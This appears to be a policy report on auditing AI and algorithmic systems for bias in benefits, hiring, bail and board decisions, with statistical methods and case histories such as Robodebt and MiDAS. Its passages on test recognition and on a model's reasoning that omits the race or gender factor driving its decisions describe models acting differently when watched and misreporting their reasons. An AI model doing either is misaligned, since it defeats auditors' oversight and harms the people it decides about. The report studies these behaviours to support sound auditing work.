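Repeated runs also make it possible to examine one tenant's claim. With 1,000 runs under each name, the margin of error on the gap in success rates is at most about 4.4 percentage points. A tenant could show, for example, that her claim had a 60% chance of success under one name and 45% under another. But the board can't count 1,000 runs as 1,000 tenants, because they all test the same claim.

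Large tests also detect differences too small to matter. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) found statistically significant differences in sentence length between race and gender groups in AI-written CV summaries, but the differences were less than one token, a unit no longer than a word. The board should therefore compare any gap with the gap the charter tolerates.

Running many tests creates false alarms. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) ran McNemar's test 720 times to see whether models answered exam questions differently when given personas of different sex, ethnicity or migrant status. Five results were significant, and only two remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. A city that tests ten groups on five kinds of claim runs 50 tests, and at the usual 5% significance level should expect two or three false alarms even from an unbiased AI.

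### Experiments on hiring and aid

In 2023, Alex Tamkin and colleagues found that a language model favoured women and minorities in simple scenarios, and that telling it not to discriminate largely removed this bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether such instructions still work in more realistic hiring decisions. They gave commercial and open models real CVs with different names and asked whether to interview the candidate.

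In the simple version, the instructions kept the gaps close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added the employer's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, consistently favouring black candidates over white ones and women over men. The language about diversity in Meta's description of itself does not seem to explain the gaps, which were about as large after the researchers deleted it.

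The models' explanations didn't reveal the bias. For 63 CVs, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the researchers changed the candidate's race or gender, but its written reasoning never mentioned either. A review board that reads an AI's reasons could easily miss this kind of bias.

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the bias inside four open models. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations. They averaged the activations for texts about each group and used the difference between the averages to find a direction associated with race and another with gender. While the model was deciding, they moved its activations along each direction to the midpoint between the two groups. This always reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points, and usually to below 1. It also lowered one model's score on a general knowledge test by 3.7 points, though two others lost less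 than half a point. A city that rents a model through a supplier's website couldn't make this edit itself.

The way a question is asked can change the direction of the bias. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) gave 14 models requests for help with rent, medical bills or education. The models slightly favoured black, Hispanic and Asian applicants over white ones when rating requests one at a time, but placed Asian applicants slightly lower than white ones when ranking requests side by side.

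In another task, the models divided $10,000 among several applicants. When the requests were identical except for names that signalled race, nearly all the models gave everyone the same amount. When the requests also described different situations, which made the comparison less obvious, the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121. The cause of the hardship mattered more than race. Applicants who had lost their income through no fault of their own received $469 more on average than those whose own choices had caused their hardship. A city might consider that a bias too, if its law makes the cause of hardship irrelevant.

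Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models and didn't find it. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction. Their prompts were minimal, so the result is compatible with the larger gaps that Karvonen and Marks found in realistic settings. An employer's instructions could still bring out a bias that a general test misses.

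Vohra and Ravikiran also planted disparities in the triage rankings to check what their test could detect. The test measured a planted gap of 0.50 standard deviations as 0.48, but couldn't reliably distinguish gaps of 0.10 or less from zero. The review board could run the same check by altering some of the AI's recorded decisions before the analysis. In the study, being listed first improved a candidate's ranking by about as much as any demographic difference, or more. If an AI ranks applicants, the board therefore has to shuffle their order.

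An average over many cases can also conceal bias. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) tested 11 models on reported incidents. In English, nine of the 11 recommended a stronger response to an abandoned bag near a subway if the person involved appeared to be Muslim. For someone loitering near a monument, a few models recommended a much weaker response if the person appeared to be Muslim. These opposite effects would partly cancel out in a combined average, so the board should also report its results by type of claim.

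Test cases can also check for bias based on attributes other than demographic group. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) gave five models legal scenarios that people had judged in earlier research. Prestige swayed the models less than it swayed people, but the models were more inclined than people to see victims as morally better. Reusing scenarios like these lets an institution compare an AI with the humans who might replace it.

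### Testing a member that votes on policy

An AI member may also lean towards a party or an institution. This is harder to test, because a vote on policy often has no right answer. Researchers have mostly used questionnaires, but a model's answers may not reliably predict how it votes.

*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) gave 66 models a questionnaire that Swiss voters use to compare candidates. The models generally agreed most with parties on the left. The study then asked nine leading models to vote on 48 real Swiss referendums. One refused almost every time, and most of the other eight were closest to parties of the centre or centre-right. A model's position on the questionnaire didn't predict its votes.

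Two models voted no on almost everything. One of them, Grok 4.20, supported three of the 48 proposals, rejecting 91% of the progressive ones and 94% of the conservative ones. On a real board, a member who voted this way would look left-wing when conservatives proposed a change and right-wing when progressives did. A test therefore needs proposals in both directions, such as raising a rent limit and lowering it. An AI that rejects both probably prefers the status quo.

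An AI's answer can also depend on the language of the question. Mistral's model gave the same answer in all four Swiss national languages on only half of the referendums, compared with 98% for GPT-5.4. A board that works in more than one language should test the AI in each.

Past votes are convenient test cases, but a model may have learned the results from news reports. GPT-5.4 matched the outcome in 47 of the 48 referendums. Barmettler found no significant drop in matches for votes held after a model's release, though he had few such votes. Unpublished proposals would be safer test cases.

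*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen, Burakowski and colleagues, 2026) tested models on thousands of motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments. The models agreed most with left-wing and green parties, which seems to conflict with the Swiss result. But the models were mostly small or old, and the texts were different. A model that approves most motions will also agree most with whichever parties approve most motions, even if it has no deeper political leaning.

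Their paired test is more useful for a board. They kept each motion the same but told the model that a particular party had proposed it. For each party, they calculated

sponsor effect = (motions supported with the party named − motions supported with no party named) ÷ all motions.

In a hypothetical example, an AI supports 300 of 500 motions when no sponsor is named and 260 when a conservative party is named, so naming the party lowers support by 8 percentage points. Chen and colleagues found that most of the models they tested were less supportive of motions attributed to right-wing parties. Some models, such as Llama 2, became more supportive when almost any party was named.

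If an AI judges a proposal differently depending on who sponsors it, that is better evidence of a fault than a general lean, because the proposal hasn't changed. Samruk-Kazyna could test SKAI for this by giving it the same investment proposal twice, once from the portfolio company whose supercomputer runs SKAI and once from another company in the group. The sponsor's record may be relevant to an investment, so both versions should include the same record. Political lean is more a matter for the institution to decide. People on boards have political views too, and an institution may accept an AI member that leans a little, as long as the institution publishes the test results.

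### Names, addresses and race

A name is an imperfect signal of race because it may also suggest class or nationality. An address is a worse signal because it can also affect how much housing benefit a tenant is entitled to. If the AI treats two names or addresses differently, the board can't be sure which association caused the difference.

Signalling a trait in more than one way helps to identify the cause of a gap. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) signalled gender through names in one experiment and through pronouns added to neutral names in another. If both methods produce a similar gap, gender is the more likely explanation. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership of a college's alumni network. Some models favoured candidates from historically black colleges. The internal edit, built from other data, also reduced this gap, which suggests that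 the models were inferring race from the college. Hiding names from an AI may therefore not be enough to prevent racial bias.

A deeper objection is that nobody can change a person's race while holding everything else fixed. Race can affect where people live, which schools they attend and how employers treat them, so a test that holds these things fixed may miss much of what racial discrimination consists of. For example, an AI could penalise everyone from a mostly black district and still pass a test that changes only names.

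The objection is right that a pass shows only that the AI doesn't react to the signals in the test. But the objection does little to weaken the evidence from a failure. If the law makes a tenant's name irrelevant and the AI decides her claim differently because of it, the decision is faulty whatever one thinks race is.

Self-employment is a simpler example of the same difficulty. If the board changes "self-employed" to "employed" on the form but leaves the tax return in the file, the AI will find no payslip and refuse both versions, so the test will miss the fault. If the board replaces the tax return with payslips showing the same income, the AI will grant that version and refuse the original. The second test is better because the tenant's income is what matters in law, and either document can prove it. The board has to make this kind of legal judgement before it decides what to hold fixed.

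### When the AI recognises a test

An AI may behave better if it can tell that someone is testing it. Vohra and Ravikiran asked models an open-ended question about what a set of near-identical applications was for. The models identified it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time, but only 2% of the time when the applications also differed in quality.

It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's decisions. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that telling models a prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias it measured. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which reasoning models' remarks that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may instead behave worse in a simulation because its actions have no consequences there. The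 equal sums in Lukk's experiment are also ambiguous, since equal treatment is right when two people have identical needs.

The city can make its tests harder for the AI to recognise than most researchers can, because it has real files. The board should never show the AI both versions of a claim together. It could mix the test claims with ordinary ones, spread the pairs over several weeks and use the same format as the live system, while keeping the test decisions from reaching tenants. The board can also compare the results with the AI's decisions on real claims, where there was no test to recognise.

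### When the model changes

In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) examined how long a test result lasts. Facchini asked models whether to invest in a start-up, and how much, changing only the founder's name and university. The study collected 248,400 decisions over 13 months. Of the four models in the first round, only GPT-4.1 was still available in the same way a year later.

GPT-4.1's overall pattern of bias had changed, although its name and date stamp had not. Its preference for founders from elite universities had fallen by about a fifth, and an earlier preference for French names over white American ones had disappeared. Neither change is certain on its own, because each round of the test included 5,400 decisions but only 36 names, and no single change remained significant once Facchini grouped the decisions by name and corrected for the number of comparisons.

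The newer models also favoured elite founders, sometimes in a different way. DeepSeek's earlier model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than other founders, and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. Its successor funded them 33 points more often but gave only about €9,000 more. A reviewer who compared only the sums given to funded founders would have thought the bias had shrunk.

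New York City lets employers rely on a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year. Facchini found that AI providers give between zero and six months' notice of changes, so a model can change well before the audit expires. The housing department should run its test after every announced update, and once a month in case of unannounced ones. Half of the pairs could stay the same each time to keep the results comparable, and half could be new so that a supplier can't prepare the AI for them. With 200 pairs and five runs of each copy, a full test takes 2,000 decisions, which is only as many routine claims as the AI handles in two months. Staff have to read only the pairs whose two copies got different decisions.

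## How can the record of real decisions reveal bias?

The record of an AI's decisions can show how many real tenants it has treated badly and reveal faults that nobody thought to test for, if the record is long enough and the auditor compares the right things. Constructed cases only show how the AI reacts when somebody changes a name or a document.

### How many cases are enough?

Suppose an AI approves 60% of claims from one group and 50% from another. An auditor wants a test with an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size (its power) and only a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no gap. The number of cases needed in each group is about

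n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)] ÷ (p₁−p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the approval rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and the 80%. For 60% and 50%, n is about 384. For 60% and 55% it is about 1,530, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of cases.

If the invented appeals board decides 80 appeals a year, half from each group, it would need almost ten years to collect 384 from each. The model behind the AI member would probably have changed several times by then. One year of appeals would reliably reveal only a gap of about 30 percentage points or more. The board therefore can't rely on the AI member's voting record and needs constructed cases instead.

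The housing department is in a much better position to detect a gap because it receives 1,000 routine claims a month. Only 100 of these come from self-employed tenants, however, and this smaller group limits how quickly the department can detect a gap. At that ratio, it needs about 217 self-employed claims to detect a gap between 60% and 50%, which takes just over two months. Detecting a gap between 60% and 55% takes almost nine months. Gaps in wrongful refusals generally take longer to find, because staff recheck only 200 claims a month.

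A department that reports "no significant difference" should also report the smallest gap it could reliably have found. Otherwise, a department that has checked 30 claims can make the same reassuring statement as one that has checked 3,000.

### Raw gaps and adjusted gaps

Even a large sample can mislead an auditor if the groups being compared have different mixes of cases. Suppose the AI approves 90% of renewals and 60% of new claims, whichever group the tenant belongs to. Renewals make up 80% of group A's claims and 40% of group B's. The AI then approves 84% of group A's claims and 72% of group B's, a gap of 12 points, even though it treats the two groups alike within each type of claim. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, because the comparison leaves out a relevant variable, the type of claim.

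Adjusting for everything on file can hide real bias. The housing AI refuses people without payslips. If the auditor compares self-employed tenants without payslips only with other tenants without payslips, the gap may disappear, and the payslip rule that caused it will look like an innocent explanation. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, discuss this second error, included-variable bias. They quote the legal scholar Ian Ayres on the *Griggs* case, in which an employer required a diploma. An analysis that compared only applicants with the same education would have concealed the effect of that requirement.

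Even adjusting for renewals might be a mistake. If staff once wrongly stopped benefits for many people in group B, those people now have to make new claims instead of renewing, and the adjustment would treat this result of past unfairness as a neutral fact about their cases.

Jung and colleagues propose adjusting only for what the decision is supposed to depend on. An analyst first uses all the available information to estimate each person's chance of having the relevant quality, such as carrying a weapon or being eligible for a benefit. The analyst then compares decisions about people with the same estimated chance and checks how far an unrecorded factor could change the result. When Jung and colleagues applied this method to 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011, they found that officers searched black and Hispanic people for weapons more often than white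 people with the same estimated chance of carrying one. These gaps were substantially larger than those found after adjusting for all the available information.

### The outcome test

The economist Gary Becker suggested looking at what happens after a favourable decision. If a bank's black borrowers repay their loans more often than its white borrowers, the bank may be lending only to exceptionally reliable black applicants. The outcome test compares these success rates, and it doesn't require the auditor to know everything the bank knew.

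The outcome test can go wrong because it averages over everyone above the threshold for a decision, while discrimination concerns where that threshold is. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives a simple example of this problem. In it, white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10%, so they find contraband in 75% of their searches of white drivers and 50% of their searches of black drivers. Under the outcome test, they would appear to search black drivers on weaker evidence, although they used the same threshold for everyone.

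*A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) combines success rates with approval rates. If one group of applicants is generally better qualified and the bar is the same for everyone, that group will usually be approved more often and succeed more often. A group that is approved less often but succeeds more often has therefore probably faced a higher bar. Gaebler and Goel prove this under the main assumption that, as the estimated chance of success rises, the share of people at that level who belong to a given group either only rises or only falls.

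The assumption fails when one group is much easier to judge than the other. Simoiu and colleagues construct two situations in which officers search 71% of "red" drivers and find contraband on 39% of those searched, and search 64% of "blue" drivers and find contraband on 44%. Officers need less suspicion to search red drivers in one situation and blue drivers in the other, but the combined test would indicate bias against red drivers in both.

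How often this happens in practice is debatable. Simoiu and colleagues call the second situation ordinary, and found that the outcome test could mislead in their data on 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina. Gaebler and Goel report that their assumption held approximately in each of the areas they examined, which were lending, law-school admissions, bail and policing, and that the combined test tolerates violations of the size they observed. When they applied it to 2.8 million police stops in California, they found widespread discrimination in searches of black and Hispanic people. Goel worked on both papers, so the later one is probably best read as an attempt to find out how much the earlier warning matters. A city could use the combined test as a first check, but it should be careful with groups whose papers are harder to interpret.

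Self-employed tenants may be such a group. In a typical month, the housing AI approves 50 of their 100 claims, and all 50 approvals are correct. It approves 750 of the other 900 claims, and 745 of those approvals are correct. The self-employed are approved less often, and their approvals are more often correct, so both parts of the test suggest that the AI holds them to a higher bar. The difference in approval rates is obvious within a month, but the difference in success rates, 100% against 99.3%, is tiny. Even a year with no wrong grants to self-employed tenants would have about a 2% chance of happening by luck. The outcome test is weak when nearly every approval is correct, and rechecking refusals would expose the fault much sooner.

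### Outcomes that nobody sees

Rechecking refusals isn't always possible. A judge who detains a defendant never learns whether the defendant would have come to court if released. This is the selective-labels problem, in which past decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. The city's tool for flagging misstated incomes would have the same problem if staff investigated only flagged claims, because they would learn how often flags were right but not how many misstatements the tool missed. The department can solve this by investigating a random sample of unflagged claims, but a court can't release dangerous defendants at random to collect the missing data.

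Assigning cases at random to people or an AI avoids part of the problem. Suppose a larger city sends 10,000 benefit claims to staff and 10,000 to an AI by lottery, and later checks every claim that either granted.

| | Staff | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct grants | 7,800 | 7,600 |
| Wrong grants | 200 | 150 |
| Wrongful refusals, if E tenants in each set are eligible | E − 7,800 | E − 7,600 |

Nobody knows how many eligible tenants applied, but the lottery gave the AI and the staff about the same number of them. The AI therefore wrongly refused about 200 more tenants than the staff did and wrongly approved 50 fewer, making about 150 more errors overall. The city can repeat this comparison for each group of tenants. If nearly all of the 200 were self-employed, self-employed tenants are worse off under the AI than they were under the staff. The comparison doesn't reveal how many eligible tenants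 the staff refused, so it can't show that either the AI or the staff is unbiased.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) applies the same reasoning to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge decided whether arrested people had to pay cash bail. In randomly selected cases, the judge also saw a recommendation from a risk-assessment tool that uses age and criminal history but not race or gender. The interim data cover 1,891 cases. The judge's decision differed from the tool's recommendation in about 30% of cases when the judge had not seen it and 25% when the judge had. Seeing the recommendation did not significantly change the judge's error rate.

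In this trial the tool never decided alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could calculate only a range for how it would have performed. But the range was narrow enough to show that following the tool automatically would have led to more errors than the judge made in predicting missed court dates and new violent crime. It would have imposed cash bail on more people who didn't need it. A large language model also did worse than the judge, though that result is from 2024 and is weak evidence about current models.

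Researchers running a trial like this have to decide what to randomise. If a judge sees AI recommendations in some cases and not in others, she may learn from them and decide the remaining cases differently. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) makes recommendations for experiments in which people use an algorithm repeatedly. A city could limit this effect by randomly assigning whole offices to work with or without the AI, but 20 offices provide far less evidence than 2,000 separately assigned claims.

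Companies have run much larger trials in hiring. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters evaluated the interviews and made the decisions. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer. To judge whether the AI was fairer, an auditor would also need to know whether that increase differed between groups. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) examined biased judgement more directly in another field experiment, and found evidence of several cognitive biases in human recruiters' assessments but not in the AI's.

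### Bail judges in New York

Institutions sometimes assign cases almost at random without planning an experiment. In New York City, defendants arrested at the same time and place were assigned to judges almost at random. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) used this in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, which covers 595,186 cases and 268 judges between November 2008 and November 2013.

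The judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than black defendants. To learn how much of this gap was unjustified, the researchers had to compare defendants with the same potential for misconduct, meaning missing court or being arrested for a new crime. They could observe misconduct only among defendants whom a judge had released.

The researchers used the most lenient judges to estimate how often defendants of each race would commit misconduct if all were released. The records of a judge who released everyone would show these rates directly, because her defendants resemble those in any other courtroom. No such judge exists, but her rates can be estimated from the trend among real judges. In an invented example, misconduct rates are 20% for a judge who releases 70% of defendants, 24% for one who releases 80% and 28% for one who releases 90%. Extending the trend to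 100% gives an estimate of 32%. The researchers did this separately for each race and estimated that 34.6% of white defendants and 43.6% of black defendants would have committed misconduct if released.

Arnold and colleagues used these rates to work out how often judges released defendants of each race who would have committed misconduct, and how often they released those who would not. Averaged over both kinds of defendant, a gap of 4.2 points remained, or 62% of the original 6.8. By the most conservative estimate, about 87% of judges contributed to disparities of some kind. Adjusting for criminal history and type of crime reduced the gap by another 0.7 points, but Arnold and colleagues regard this reduction as included-variable bias, since a longer criminal record may reflect discrimination by the police.

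Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, applied the method to software. They trained a model on released defendants to predict misconduct without using race, ethnicity or gender, and set it to recommend release in 73% of cases, the same rate as the judges. It recommended release for white defendants 7.9 percentage points more often than for black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. This was 76% of the 10.4-point gap before accounting for that potential. A simpler model, inspired by a widely used risk tool, had a gap of 6.7 points. The researchers built both models themselves, so the results don't measure the bias of any tool that a court was using.

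The gap comes mainly from defendants who would have committed misconduct. The model would release about 65% of the white defendants in this group (22.6% of all white defendants, out of the 34.6% who would have committed misconduct), but only about 49% of the black defendants (21.3% out of 43.6%). Among defendants who would have behaved well, the racial gap was not statistically significant. A charter that counted only wrongful detentions might therefore have passed this model, even though its mistaken releases favored white defendants.

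The selective-labels problem mattered little here. An estimate based only on released defendants was 1.2 points lower than the corrected one. The problem could matter more in a system that approves a small share of cases, because the line would have to extend much further beyond the data. In *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2025), the same researchers removed differences in a model's inputs between people with the same potential for misconduct. The new algorithms eliminated the measured discrimination and predicted more accurately.

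Arnold and colleagues suggest that the method could work for officials who decide government benefits. It needs many decision-makers, some stricter than others, who receive similar cases. A city that gives every claim to one AI loses this variation, which is another reason to keep sending a random share of live claims to different staff members.

### Checking every month

An institution will want to monitor its AI continuously instead of waiting years for a study. The danger is that frequent checks produce false alarms. Suppose the review board tests all the data collected so far at the end of each month for ten months, using a 5% test each time. An unbiased AI has about a 19% chance of failing at least once. (Ten separate tests on new data would give 40%, but each of these checks reuses the earlier months.)

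The board could make each test stricter. One correction halves the permitted false-alarm rate with each check, from 2.5% at the first to 1.25% at the second. By the tenth check the rate is about 0.005%, and the test can hardly detect anything.

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) describes a better method, in which an imaginary sceptic starts with one unit of money and repeatedly bets that the AI is unfair. If the AI treats both groups alike, the bets are fair and she can't expect to make money, so her becoming rich is evidence of bias. Her wealth is an e-process, a running score whose expected value never exceeds 1 when there is no bias, no matter when the auditor stops.

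Ville's inequality turns this into an alarm. Let M be a score that is never negative and that, given everything known so far, is not expected to rise. Then

P(M ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α × (expected starting value of M).

If the value starts at 1 and α = 0.05, it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 when the AI is unbiased. The board can check it every month, every day or after every claim without increasing that risk.

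For the housing AI, staff could take claims that their rechecks have found eligible, and pair each self-employed tenant with another tenant at random. After each pair, they multiply the score by

1 + λ × (Y₀ − Y₁),

where Y₀ is 1 if the AI granted the other tenant's claim and 0 if it refused, Y₁ is the same for the self-employed tenant, and λ is the stake. With λ fixed at 0.5, the score rises by half when the AI refuses only the self-employed tenant, falls by half when it refuses only the other tenant, and otherwise stays the same. An invented run might go like this.

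| Pairs | What the AI did | Multiplier | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Granted both claims each time | 1 | 1 |
| 4–5 | Refused only the self-employed tenant, twice | 1.5² | 2.25 |
| 6 | Refused only the other tenant | 0.5 | 1.13 |
| 7–12 | Refused only the self-employed tenant four times and granted both claims twice | 1.5⁴ | 5.70 |
| 13–22 | Refused only the self-employed tenant four times, the last in pair 22, and granted both claims six times | 1.5⁴ | 28.8 |

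The score passes 20 at pair 22, and the board can raise the alarm immediately. The monthly sample contains about 16 eligible self-employed tenants, so this would happen in the second month. Under the charter, an alarm could trigger an automatic suspension or restriction but not removal.

A fixed stake of 0.5 works well when the gap is large. If the AI granted 50% of one group's claims and 45% of the other's, the score would tend to shrink, because losing half of it outweighs gaining half. Chugg and colleagues therefore adjust the stake, λ, after every pair, using only earlier results, and let it go negative so the sceptic can bet on bias in the opposite direction. Staff must also choose each pair and its stake before looking at that pair's decisions. If they could drop an inconvenient pair, the guarantee would no longer hold.

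If the charter tolerates a gap of five percentage points, the board can subtract 0.05 from Y₀ − Y₁ before multiplying by λ. The alarm then responds to evidence of a gap larger than five points. To monitor both directions, the board can keep a score for each and raise the alarm when either reaches 40. Small gaps still take a long time to find, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed, and sometimes increases it even more.

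Chugg and colleagues compared betting with repeated conventional tests on data about credit, income and health insurance. The conventional tests produced far too many false alarms without a correction, and were usually slower than betting with one. In another experiment, the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps, and the betting method still detected the change. The method may miss bias that appears only briefly. The board could start a new score after each known update, but each new score has its own 5% risk of a false alarm.

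### What an auditor needs

For all of these methods, the auditor needs a log of individual decisions, because monthly approval rates are not enough. The log should include refusals and claims that tenants withdrew, along with the information the AI had at the time and any later correction by staff. It should also record how each claim reached the AI or a member of staff, because claims are no longer assigned at random if supervisors send difficult ones to their best people, and this affects any comparison between people and the AI.

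The same applies to the rechecked sample. If staff look mostly at claims that tenants have appealed, the sample will contain a higher share of errors than claims overall. Chugg and colleagues show how to correct for uneven sampling by giving more weight to the kinds of case that the sample underrepresents. The correction requires knowing each kind of case's chance of being chosen, so the department should record those chances when it draws the sample.

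A yearly average can hide a serious fault in one model version. If one version had a gap of 12 points for three months and its successor had none for nine, the annual gap would be only three points. The auditor should be able to separate decisions by model version and instructions, and to mark any date when results shift without a recorded update.

Data on group membership are often the hardest to get. The benefit form records whether a tenant is self-employed, but it might not record ethnicity or disability. European data-protection law forbids organisations to process such data unless an exception applies. Not collecting the data makes deliberate discrimination harder, but it also prevents a city from finding out whether it discriminates by accident. One compromise is to let a separate body, such as a statistics office, hold the group data, link them to the decisions and give the auditor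 only the results.

Guessing ethnicity from names is a poor substitute for knowing it. Suppose two groups are the same size and the guesses are right 80% of the time, with mistakes equally likely in both groups and unrelated to the AI's decisions. A true gap of 10 percentage points between the groups will look like a gap of 6, and the auditor will need almost three times as many cases to detect it. If the guesses are less accurate for people the AI treats worse, the measured gap could be further off.

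An outside auditor also needs access that the department and the supplier can't quietly narrow. A supplier that chooses which months and groups to include and which adjustments to make can often find a comparison that makes its system look fair. Chugg and colleagues acknowledge that better statistics don't determine who gets the data or whether auditors are independent, and warn that a badly designed audit may certify a system as fair while hiding its problems. The city's contract could let the review board's auditor query the individual records directly, in a secure room if necessary, and publish the analysis plan before seeing any decisions.

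## What happened when governments withdrew faulty or biased systems?

Outside auditors rarely get that kind of access, and the faults in the best-known government systems came to light in other ways. Five governments have withdrawn or cut back automated systems after complaints. Australia's Robodebt raised debts against welfare recipients. A Dutch model flagged risky childcare benefit applications. Michigan's MiDAS looked for fraud in unemployment claims. A British tool sorted visa applications, and a Swedish model chose which parents to investigate for benefit fraud.

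Some of these systems were not AI in the modern sense. Robodebt's central calculation was a division anyone could do by hand, and the British tool relied partly on a list of countries. The Swedish model used machine learning, so its software worked out the risk scores from past cases instead of following rules somebody wrote.

The simple systems are still good evidence about removal. Whether a government stops a system depends on who hears the complaints, who can give the order, and who would lose money or be embarrassed by giving it. These factors depend little on the software. If anything, a simple system should be easier to stop, because a lawyer or an accountant can check its method without an engineer. The older cases are weaker evidence on other problems, such as a supplier changing a model without notice.

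### Two systems that found debts and fraud

Australia's Department of Human Services designed Robodebt, which started in July 2015, to recover benefits overpaid since the financial year 2010–11. The scheme relied on income averaging. In a hypothetical case, a student earns $2,000 a fortnight from July to December, loses her job, and claims benefits from January to June. Her income for the year is $26,000, which averages $1,000 over 26 fortnights. She therefore appears to have earned $1,000 in each fortnight she claimed benefits, and to owe money, even though she reported her income correctly.

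The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that began in 2022, found that income averaging did not produce accurate results or comply with the legal rules. A debt based only on averaging had no proper legal basis, even if the amount happened to be right.

Reported figures for the damage differ, partly because some measure debts raised and others measure money recovered. Mortgage Business, a trade publication, reports that the government raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, about $2,000 each. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and the government reached a $1.2 billion settlement with victims in 2020.

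MiDAS accused people of fraud and was designed to work without human oversight, Bridge Michigan reports. Between late 2013 and mid-2015 it flagged 53,633 cases. State officials later reviewed some of them and found that it was wrong in 93%, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The overall error rate may be lower, because the reviewed cases may have been weaker than the rest. Bridge Michigan says the system flagged 40,000 people with valid claims, about 75% of the total if each person had one case. Even 75% would be a terrible error rate for a system whose findings forced many people to pay money back.

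A government can remain dependent on a system long after it wants to be rid of it. Michigan agreed to sweeping reforms in 2017 but kept its unemployment insurance software. At the end of 2023, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency still described its old technology as due for replacement (*UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed*, 2023). Bridge Michigan reports that the agency had chosen the consultancy Deloitte to build a successor for $78 million and expected to need two years to put it into operation.

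### Three systems that chose whom to check

The other three systems selected whose applications officials would examine more closely. A family can run out of money during an investigation, even though an investigation sounds milder than a debt notice.

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit to about 583,000 households, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the national data-protection regulator. The tax authority used a risk classification model on applications. In July 2020 the AP called the tax authority's processing of second nationalities unlawful and discriminatory. The tax authority should have removed records of dual nationality in 2014, but it still held them for more than 1.4 million people in May 2018, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). The tax authority said it had deleted the data by mid-2020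 and had already stopped using them in the risk model, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

The authority also falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and carers of fraud, as Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021) recounts. An accusation could also start with an official or a tip-off, so that number is not the model's error rate.

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, had used its visa "streaming tool" since 2015. Applicants from certain countries were more likely to get a red rating, which meant extra scrutiny and a lower chance of a visa, according to the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity. JCWI argued that this was direct race discrimination. It also argued that the tool's past results influenced its later ratings, as JCWI's barristers at Monckton Chambers (2020) explain. For example, if applicants from two countries are equally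 strong, officials might refuse 10% after an ordinary check but 15% after the stricter check triggered by a red rating. If only one country starts on the suspect list, its higher refusal rate will seem to justify keeping it there the next year.

It is hard to say how large the effect was in practice. The Home Office admitted having a list of higher-risk countries but did not publish it, Computer Weekly reports. The department dropped the tool but rejected the claim of racial discrimination, according to HuffPost UK.

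There is much better evidence about the Swedish model, which scored people who claimed benefit for staying at home with a sick child. Försäkringskassan, the social insurance agency, had used it since 2013. The investigative journalism group Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* obtained data on 6,129 people whom the agency investigated in 2017, as Lighthouse Reports describes in *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine*. The model had selected 5,082 of them, and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random.

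In the random group, women made no more mistakes than men, but the model was more than 1.5 times as likely to select women. Among people who had made no mistake, it selected women at more than 1.7 times the rate for men, and people with a foreign background at 2.4 times the rate for people with a Swedish background. Any one applicant was unlikely to be selected, since the model chose about one case for every 190 applications.

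The finding on foreign background depends partly on the measure, much as in the COMPAS dispute. The model's flags were correct 1.2 times as often for people with a foreign background as for people with a Swedish one, so the agency could have defended the model on predictive value. Its treatment of women is harder to defend because flags on women were also slightly less likely to be correct than flags on men. All these figures describe the model in 2017. Försäkringskassan refused to release its newer evaluations, so nobody outside the agency knows whether the disparities had shrunk by the time it withdrew the model.

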